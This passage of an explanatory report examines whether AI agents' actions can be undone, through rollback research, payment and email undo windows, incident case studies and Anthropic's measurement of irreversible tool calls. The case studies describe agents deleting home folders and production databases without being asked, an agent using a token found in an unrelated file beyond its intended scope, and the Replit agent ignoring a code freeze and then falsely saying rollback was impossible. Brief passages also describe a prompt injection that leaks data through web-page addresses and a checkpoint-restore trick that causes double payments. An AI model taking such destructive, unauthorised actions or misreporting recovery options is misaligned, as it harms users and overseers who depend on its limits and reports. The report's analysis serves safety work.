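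Chang and Geng tested *SagaLLM* on planning puzzles, not on real bookings, so their results don't show that cancellations would work. But the puzzles illustrate why a system should keep its record of past actions outside the model, since an agent that misremembers what it has done can't reliably undo it. In one puzzle, a driver called Pat has to collect wedding guests, and a traffic alert arrives at 1:00 pm. The model DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which Pat sets off for the airport just after 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there by 12:40.

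*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves less of the recovery to the model. Ordinary software logs each tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, for example that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", and if they don't, a model guesses the pairs.

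In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, *SagaLLM* in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. The samples are tiny, and the *SagaLLM* results come from a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair because the published code did not run. But the results are a reason not to assume that better models will make recovery reliable.

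A system can also compensate too much. On a scheduling task with no compute limit, the repaired *SagaLLM* kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. On live systems, each compensation would have been another action with its own effects.

A more basic flaw for anyone counting irreversible actions is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Its rollback could finish without an error while a sent email remains in someone's inbox. A count based on RAC's log would have to treat calls to these tools as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do with unknown calls, or it would leave out the actions that matter most.

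Other researchers have proposed similar designs. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction that commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them, but they object that people can check such a recovery path only after the actions have happened. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

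### When a colleague has changed something since

All these methods are simplest when nobody else touches the data. Suppose the warehouse agent has committed its changes, leaving A at 50 crates, and a colleague then sells five, leaving 45. If someone uses the log to restore the old value, A goes back to 100 instead of the correct 95, and the sale disappears from the records.

Gray saw this problem in 1981 and described a partial solution. The log can record the change, here a reduction of 50, instead of the old value. Undoing the task then means adding 50 to the current figure, which gives $45 + 50 = 95$. This works because additions and subtractions, unlike edits to a paragraph, give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that no one knew how far the trick would generalise.

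Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. Their software saved a copy of the file, made the agent's edit, and in some cases added a later edit by someone else. The simplest method restored the saved copy. A more cautious method restored it only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved copy to remove the agent's change and leave the rest of the file alone.

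| Later edit | Put back the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| To another paragraph | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| To the same line | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

The researchers repeated each combination with four versions of the file and got the same result every time. In a fourth situation, the software could not save a copy first, and it withheld the agent's edit. There were 48 observations in all. Restoring the snapshot always brought back the original file, but it also destroyed any edits a colleague had made since. When both edits were to the same line, none of the methods could remove one and keep the other, so a person would have to decide.

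They found the same problem in 32 observations of Git and SQLite, which covered 16 situations with two sets of text each. In Git, a commit is a saved version of a project, and a standard undo moves the project's main record back by one commit. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the record and leaves the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stays on disk. In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent created also deletes any row a colleague has since added to it. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would show a perfect recovery.

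Simple checks prevented these losses. For example, before restoring an old database value, software can check that the current value is still the one the agent wrote. In the experiments, software with this check reversed the agent's update when a colleague had changed a different row, and did nothing when the colleague had changed the same row.

Some undo commands did not fully restore the earlier state, even when nobody else was involved. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists Git commits as restorable, and the documented undo worked for ordinary commits. When a commit was made during a merge, in which Git combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but not the markers that record the merge in progress. Without those markers, the next commit would look like ordinary work, and the project's history would not show the merge. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the restorable label needs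 a condition, though another recovery method might still work.

In their browser tests, recovery also depended on software that neither the agent nor its user controls. The researchers typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab, and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor (one with formatting buttons) was lost in all three. If the page saved every change to the browser's local storage, the full draft came back in all three. The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browsers alone may not explain the differences.

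These results do not measure how often recovery fails, because Waghmare and Sufi used artificial files and chose situations to test particular claims about recovery. They also did not test simultaneous edits, crashes or expired backups.

The experiments still matter for counting because they show that it can become too late to cleanly undo an action long before a backup expires. If a colleague builds on an agent's edit after ten minutes, nobody can simply restore the old copy. This suggests that irreversible actions could be linked to integration depth in part because the more people build on an agent's work, the fewer of its actions anyone can cleanly undo. A count made at the moment of each action would miss the actions that become irreversible later.

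Agents can also destroy colleagues' work directly. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, the company added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

### Mistakes that people find late

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the less these tools can do. A transaction can be aborted only before it commits. After that, a log or snapshot may still help, but more people will have changed the data or acted on it. If the warehouse figures were wrong for a month, purchasing staff may have ordered stock and sales staff may have turned customers away. Restoring the figures does not reverse those decisions.

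In principle, software could record every decision that relied on each figure. Gray describes an early proposal for a database that would do this and pass corrections on to those decisions, but another researcher showed that the dependency records would grow exponentially. *Always-On Agents* recommends the narrower step of linking each outside effect, such as a payment or a message, to the records that justified it. If a record later proved wrong, staff would at least have a limited list of payments and messages to deal with.

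## Can a sent message or a payment be taken back?

A backup can restore a company's own database, but an email or a payment ends up with someone else. Whether anyone can take it back depends on the mail system or payment network, and often on the recipient's goodwill.

### Email and public posts

Gmail waits 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, as the user chooses, before it sends a message. "Undo send" cancels the sending during that delay and can't retrieve the message afterwards. An agent that sends email through a programming interface may get no delay, because the delay is a feature of the program people use to write email.

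After the delay, the sender's mail server passes the message to the recipient's server. Once that server accepts it, the standard mail protocol has no command for getting it back. Microsoft's Outlook can recall messages, but only from mailboxes inside the sender's organisation. An employee could therefore remove an agent's mistaken email from a colleague's inbox but not a customer's, and the colleague may already have read or forwarded it.

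A second email can correct a wrong date only if the customer reads it before acting on the first, and it can't make anyone forget information the first one disclosed.

A public post can usually be deleted at any time, a longer undo window than email has, but readers may have already copied it, and search engines or archives may have stored it. The poster also rarely knows who saw it, so a correction may not reach the same people.

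Some actions send information without looking like messages. A request for a web page includes the page's address, and an agent can be tricked into putting confidential text in that address, so a count that treats every web request as harmless reading will miss some disclosures. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have paused 18 of those actions for approval. A rule that also treated web requests as possible disclosures, once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29 and required only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings come from one older model, so the proportions may not carry over to newer ones.

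### One mistaken payment in four systems

Suppose an agent orders $500 of office chairs, and an hour later an employee notices that they are the wrong ones.

If the agent paid by card, the company's bank first authorised the payment, which means it approved the payment and set aside $500. The money moves only after the supplier claims it, which is called capture. Some suppliers capture the payment immediately and others wait until they ship the goods. Before capture, the supplier can cancel the authorisation, and the company loses only the use of the $500 until its bank releases the hold. If the supplier never captures the payment, the hold expires, typically after about a week for online purchases.

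After capture, the supplier can give a refund, which is a new payment in the other direction. The refund often takes several days, and the supplier may not get its processing fee back. The company may also have to pay to return the chairs.

If the supplier refuses, the company can ask its bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the supplier. Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days, counted from a date that depends on the type of dispute. The company needs a recognised reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and an agent choosing the wrong chairs does not clearly count as one. The supplier can contest the claim with evidence, and the bank then decides. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling chargebacks, a merchant that loses can ask the card network for a binding ruling. The filing fee is hundreds of dollars, and a merchant that loses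 again forfeits it, so few would seek a ruling over a $500 order.

The payment company Mollie explains in *How does liability shift work for card payments?* that when a buyer passes a strong identity check, such as confirming a phone payment with a fingerprint, the card issuer can become liable for a fraud chargeback. The merchant is still liable for customer disputes, which probably include most complaints about an agent's poor choices.

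If the agent pays by ordinary US bank transfer, the payment goes through the ACH network in a batch. The company can usually cancel the payment before its bank sends the batch. After that, the network's rules allow a reversal within five banking days, but only for listed errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient, and not for ordering the wrong chairs. Even a permitted reversal can fail if the recipient has already withdrawn the money.

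An instant payment on either of the two US systems, FedNow and RTP, is final within seconds. The company's bank can ask for the money back, but the supplier's bank does not have to return it.

The sender of a blockchain transfer may be able to replace it with a conflicting one that has a higher fee, but only until the network confirms the original. After that, no bank or network operator can reverse it. Some issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze them at the recipient's address, but this doesn't return the money to the sender.

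In all four systems, a willing supplier can send the $500 back. The systems differ in what the company can do if the supplier refuses or turns out to be a fraudster. An instant payment to a long-standing supplier may therefore be compensable, while the same payment to a fraudster is irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues would class both payments as irreversible once they settle. Waghmare and Sufi allow for compensation, but warn that a nominal refund does not prove that all the consequences are limited. If the company missed the opening of its new office because the chairs were wrong, a full refund would not make up for it.

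### What agent payment schemes record

A person's click on "buy" is evidence of consent, but when an agent buys something, the bank may see the payment without knowing what the user asked for. Several new schemes record the user's request.

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing its development. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes mandates, which are digitally signed records of consent. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

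If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it. If not, they first sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase falls within the limits. The consent screen must run on ordinary software, not a language model.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the price range, total budget, permitted merchants and payment dates. In the documentation's example, a user authorises up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent commits to a $199 purchase 13 seconds later. The one-hour limit restricts how long the agent can act, but it gives the user no time to change their mind after the purchase.

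AP2 doesn't move money, and its specification leaves the details of dispute resolution to others. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a card network could compare a signed checkout mandate with a customer's complaint to help decide who is responsible. The mandate would give users better evidence when an agent exceeded its limits, but a useless purchase within those limits might be harder to dispute than before, since the user signed them.

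OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the agent a restricted payment token instead of the user's card details. The protocol's *Delegate payment* limits each token to one use, one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), sellers can also revoke Stripe's own version of these tokens at any time. Revoking a token only prevents future payments. For completed payments, the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment provider, as in any other online sale.

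A third scheme, x402, began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and is named after the web's "Payment Required" code, 402. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a transfer for that amount, and the website or a helper service submits it to a blockchain. In the basic version, the signed transfer has an expiry time, but nobody can charge it back once the blockchain confirms it.

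AP2 works with both cards and x402. Under the same spending limits, an agent could therefore make a card payment that the user can dispute for months or a blockchain transfer that they can't dispute at all. Knowing that a company uses AP2 reveals little about whether its agents' payments are reversible.

Card networks have also been adding rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April. A newsletter from the company TinyFish quotes Visa's rules as holding cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* notes that these rules set no separate procedure for disputes over agents, and that American Express offers cardholders some protection against agent errors.

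PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the type of card also affects whether a payment can be taken back. US credit card rules cover goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and electronic transfers, mainly covers unauthorised or incorrect transfers, and TinyFish writes that the rule generally presumes consent when someone hands their credentials to an agent.

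In November 2026 Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks over agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Fewer chargebacks may succeed as a result, which would make some agent purchases harder to reverse.

### Ways to create an undo window

A company can delay sending a message or payment to give itself more time to catch mistakes. Zhai and colleagues list deferring irreversible steps as one of the few ways to make a changed instruction less disruptive.

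The simplest way to delay a message is to have the agent write a draft and a person send it. A company can also have its software hold emails until a set time. An AP2 mandate can include a future payment date, and without one the payment is immediate. A later date helps only if the bank or payment software lets the user cancel before then, because the mandate has no field for cancelling. A merchant can also leave time to cancel by authorising a card now and capturing the payment later.

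Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer receives the goods. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft proposal, would extend AP2's mandates with escrow, delivery checks and a way to hand over disputes.

A delay is useful only if someone checks before it ends. If an agent sends emails throughout the day with a 30-second delay and an employee reviews them at 5 pm, the employee can stop only those from the last 30 seconds. Holding all the emails until 6 pm would let the employee stop any of them. But some tasks can't wait that long. One of AP2's examples is an agent that buys concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, and they may be sold out by 6 pm.

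Companies can limit the delay to riskier choices. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new standard that records the terms an agent accepts and halts higher-risk purchases until a person approves them. Approval matters because a user who sets a $3,000 holiday budget has not necessarily agreed to a non-refundable hotel.

Spending limits don't create an undo window, but they cap the loss. To work properly, they must include payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet made:

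$$\text{spent} + \text{scheduled} + \text{new payment} \le \text{budget}$$

Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget has spent $600 and scheduled another $300. A new $200 payment would bring the total to $1,100, so the software should refuse it. Software that ignored the scheduled payments would calculate a total of $800 and allow it. The payments company Dakota counts scheduled payments for this reason, and applies separate caps to each payee and to the agent as a whole.

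### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Rolling an agent back to an earlier checkpoint removes the payment from its memory but not from the bank's records, so the agent may pay again.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a label attached to each request. The bank's server stores the label with the result. If a connection fails and the software resends the request with the same label, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the server reports a conflict if a request reuses an earlier label with different details. These keys work only if the caller uses the same label when it retries a request.

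*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can defeat this protection by accident. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a faulty response that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. Bob can repeat the trick, and each payment looks legitimate by itself.

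The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show that a badly timed restore can cause a double payment, but not how often such restores occur. They also found user reports of similar problems, including resent emails and repeated charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they looked at.

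A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In a second test, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

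The record of past actions therefore has to be kept somewhere the restore doesn't affect. Ordinary software can derive the idempotency key from something stable, such as an invoice number, so that a restored agent sends the same key again. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but an agent restored to before that attempt won't remember it, so the companies that check the mandate would have to notice the reuse.

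*ACRFence* proposes such a record, in which software between the agent and its tools would log each irreversible call. After the agent was restored, a second AI model would compare its new calls with the log. If the agent repeated a payment with only the reference number changed, the software would return the old result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, and the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes an existing system, Crab, that also gives a restored agent stored responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

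Restoring an agent also affects counting. After the transfer to Bob, the agent's restored history contains one payment, but the bank's records contain two. A company that counts irreversible actions should therefore use records from the bank and the mail server, not the agent's history.

### Undo windows compared

The table uses the plain definitions of reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. Under Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule for messages to outsiders, the delivered emails and the public post would all be rated R4.

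| Action | Undo window | What may remain after recovery | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email held as a draft or in a queue | Until release | Nothing | Reversible |
| Delivered email with a wrong detail | None, but a correction is possible | Anything the reader did before the correction | Usually compensable |
| Delivered email with confidential content | None outside the organisation | The recipient's knowledge and copies | Irreversible |
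| Public post | Deletion at any time, but only from the site | Unknown readers and copies | Compensable if harmless, irreversible if confidential |
| Card payment before capture | Until capture, or about a week | A temporary hold on the money | Reversible if the merchant cancels |
| Card payment after capture | The merchant's refund period; usually 120 days for a chargeback | Fees, return costs or a lost dispute | Usually compensable |
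| US bank transfer (ACH) | Until the bank sends it; then five banking days for listed errors | Money the recipient has withdrawn | Compensable for listed errors, otherwise up to the recipient |
| Instant payment | Seconds at most | The full amount if the recipient refuses to return it | Irreversible unless the recipient cooperates |
| Blockchain transfer | Until confirmation, if the sender can replace it | The full amount if the recipient refuses, plus network fees | Irreversible unless the recipient cooperates |

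## What happened when agents deleted data or changed production systems?

Several users and companies have had to find out what they could restore after an agent made a mistake. The best-documented cases are deletions of personal files and of production databases, the live databases that a company's customers rely on.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer gave its flagship version, Sol, a clean-up task in Codex. According to *Incident 1671* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, Shumer was using a high-autonomy mode called Ultra, and a sub-agent ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes his Mac's home folder and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or moving the files to the Trash. Shumer stopped the command while it was running, but it had already deleted most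 of the files.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, explained how this usually happens in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. A setting called HOME holds the location of the user's home folder, which commands can refer to as `$HOME`. The model tries to change this setting to point to a temporary folder, then deletes the real home folder by what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". Deleting `$HOME` removes only the temporary folder if the change is in effect, but otherwise removes everything in the user's home folder.

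Three days after Shumer's loss, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported a different failure. Lemos had asked Sol for seed data, the made-up records programmers use to fill a test database. The agent also ran the project's tests, and the clean-up afterwards executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the project's test database setting contained the live database's address. OpenAI's explanation about the home folder doesn't cover this case. Anyone who ran the clean-up with that setting would have emptied the live database, but Lemos had not asked the agent to run tests.

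A third developer, Joey Kudish, reported unwanted deletions but recovered from backups, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The AI Incident Database's entries record no recovery for Shumer or Lemos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* mentions two developers who complained of irreversible losses.

Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, and it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos used it too. This mode switches off the sandbox, whose default limits should have prevented both the deletion of a home folder and the connection to a remote database. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approval prompts on. Sottiaux made a slightly weaker claim, that the deletions "most commonly" occurred in full-access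 mode without the sandbox or auto review, a separate check that rejects high-risk actions.

OpenAI had warned in its system card before release that the model could take destructive actions without asking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's list of the changes the company promised after the reports: an update to the model's standing instructions, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the software around the model. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI later instructed Codex not to reuse system settings such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and trained the models further against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026)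 adds that deletion commands now verify their target before they run.

The target check is probably the most dependable of these fixes if ordinary software performs it, because it then works even when the model doesn't follow an instruction. But it might not have helped Lemos, because the clean-up reached the same database that was specified in the project's setting.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder published a long account the next day, when the data still seemed lost.

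In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a login didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the virtual disk that holds a database) at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

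The agent needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used the token to send Railway one request containing the command `volumeDelete`. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.

PocketOS relied partly on written rules. The agent's instructions prohibited running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so an agent could have sent the deletion request without breaking that rule.

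Railway had a technical safeguard too, but it didn't cover the agent's deletion. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from the dashboard, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, although Crane wrote that it did not. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

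The backups disappeared along with the volume, and Crane blamed Railway for storing them on the volume itself. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

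The data could be restored because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, but he counts from when the two made contact. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete.

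PocketOS seems to have lost no records permanently, although its customers went a working day without them. Any bookings they entered into the three-month-old copy in the meantime would also have needed merging with the recovered data.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now also delays the deletion of backups. If the same agent sent the same request today, the customer would have two days to undo the deletion.

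### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The agent still ran commands that wiped the production database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

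The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the software enforced it. An agent working on the development version of the app could access the live data. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development and live databases, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The agent said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this at first, but later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

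A language model can give a confident answer about whether a recovery tool works without having checked. If Lemkin had accepted the answer, a deletion that the tool could reverse might have become permanent in practice. This is another reason not to rely on an agent's own report when counting irreversible actions.

### What a count would have recorded

The table applies the plain definition of an irreversible action only to the data, not to other harm such as lost working time. It assumes that Kudish knew about the backups from the start.

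| Deletion | Count soon after the deletion | Count after attempts at recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer's home folder | 1 | 1, unless copies existed elsewhere |
| Lemos's production database | 1 | 1, unless a backup existed |
| Kudish's files | 0 | 0 |
| PocketOS's production database | 1 | 0 |
| Replit's production database | 1 or more | 0 |

The PocketOS call would have changed class twice within a few days. Before the deletion, a reviewer would probably have classed it as reversible because the volume had backups. On Saturday the same reviewer would have classed it as irreversible because the backups seemed to be gone too. On Sunday the deletion proved recoverable. The final outcome fits R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, because the recovery depended on another company's staff, but a reviewer who didn't know about the disaster backups would have chosen R4 on Saturday.

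Published incident records can still describe data as permanently lost after it has been recovered. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated descriptions. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists all the backups as deleted. A researcher relying on these two entries would count two irreversible data losses, but the correct count is zero because the data was recovered in both cases.

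Anyone keeping a count could provisionally classify every destructive call immediately, then finalize the classification after a fixed period, say 30 days, in which staff try to restore the data. The provisional count would be useful as a warning, while the final count would be better for comparing deployments, provided they all use the same period.

Waiting to see whether data is recovered doesn't always settle the count, because under the plain definition, whether an action is irreversible depends on how much time people have. PocketOS could wait until Sunday for its database, but a rental clerk with a customer at the desk on Saturday morning couldn't recover the booking in time. The count for PocketOS is 0 if the records only had to come back eventually, but at least 1 if they had to come back when people needed them.

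A count also ignores severity, even among deletions. In December 2025, a Claude Code user lost most of the contents of a Mac to a single command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first three names are ordinary folders, but `~/` is the whole home folder. If there was no backup, this counts as one irreversible action, while an agent that deletes 50 scratch files one at a time, also without a backup, has a count of 50.

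If one command wiped a home folder and the month's other 19,999 tool calls were reversible, the irreversible share would be only 0.005%. A company would learn more by also recording, for each irreversible call, how much data was involved, how many people depended on it, and how many hours passed before they could work normally. The hours are worth recording for reversible calls too, because the PocketOS incident would otherwise appear harmless.

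Lemos's case raises another problem for anyone who counts irreversible actions from agents' logs. The command that emptied the database was part of a clean-up after tests. If the project's own test code issued it, the agent's log may contain only a harmless-looking request to run the tests. A reviewer would have to read the test code and the setting with the database's address to discover that this request could delete customers' records. The database's own log would show the deletion directly.

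### Why reported incidents give no rate

Calculating how often agents destroy data requires the number of deletions and the number of sessions in which a deletion could have happened. News stories and social media posts don't establish either number.

People are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one. Shumer's post drew 4.5 million views, but someone who restores a folder from a backup in five minutes has little reason to write about it. Other reports are unconfirmed. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes losing 700 GB to Codex with an earlier model. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, written months after the July deletions, lasertiger, a user of the code-hosting site GitHub, blamed Codex with the newer GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in damage. Some of these reports may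 be mistaken, and an unknown number of real losses never become public.

The number of sessions is just as uncertain. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports and that such deletions happen "extremely rarely". A handful could mean five deletions in 5,000 full-access sessions, or one in a thousand, but it could also mean five in 5 million, or one in a million.

Vaughan's observation about the sandbox has the same limitation. The absence of reports from people running Sol in the sandbox is good evidence that the sandbox works if most people were using it, but weak evidence if hardly anyone was. Deletions inside the project folder, which the sandbox permits, are also less likely to make the news because many programmers keep a copy of the project elsewhere. The sandbox's design is a better reason than the lack of reports to expect it to prevent losses like Shumer's.

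The reports also can't show that Sol deletes more often than other models. Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this to him, and OpenAI found a specific fault. But a new flagship model attracts many users and a lot of attention in its first week, so it would probably produce more reports than an older one even if both made these mistakes equally often.

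## How often do deployed agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers the ordinary tool calls that incident reports leave out. It estimates that 0.8% of these calls appeared irreversible. No other company appears to have published a comparable figure, so any estimate of how often deployed agents take irreversible actions depends heavily on Anthropic's method.

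### A sample of almost a million tool calls

Anthropic's customers build agents by connecting their own software to its Claude models through a public API. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026.

Staff could not read the calls because of privacy constraints, so Claude labelled them using the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the agent) and the conversation history. For each call, Claude judged whether the action could be undone, whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved. It could also answer that there was too little context to tell. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

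By these labels, 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Because Anthropic rounded the percentage, the exact number could be between about 7,500 and 8,500. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The 73% of calls labeled as involving a person is probably too high. When Anthropic checked labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was. For example, a transcript may contain a human's message only because the agent is moderating it. So at least 27% of calls, or about 270,000, seem to have had nobody involved.

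These percentages don't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls people were supervising, which could be anywhere from none to all. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

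New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise file edits, but it works less well for emails, because interrupting the agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

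### What counted as irreversible

Anthropic's post gives one example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, and leaves the precise definition to a technical appendix. The example fits Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, but Zhai and colleagues treat emails as compensable, so their four classes would probably give a lower share of irreversible actions. The post doesn't break down the 8,000 calls by type, so readers can't calculate how much lower from the published figures.

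Claude also had to judge each call from its context, which would rarely include the customer's backup schedule. The 0.8% is therefore closest to a provisional estimate, made before anyone has tried to recover anything.

Some of the flagged calls probably had no real effect. In one group of calls in the sample, agents were trading cryptocurrency on their own, and Anthropic could not determine whether the trades went through. It believes many apparent thefts of data were security evaluations. An email "sent" during a test reaches nobody, but the request can look identical to a real one. A customer's software may also hold an agent's email until an employee reviews it, and Anthropic can't observe that review. In both cases, the measured share of irreversible actions is higher than the true share.

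Other calls may have had lasting effects that the context didn't show, like the test run that emptied Bruno Lemos's database. A labeller would tend to miss these, which makes the measured share too low. Anthropic has not estimated the size of either error.

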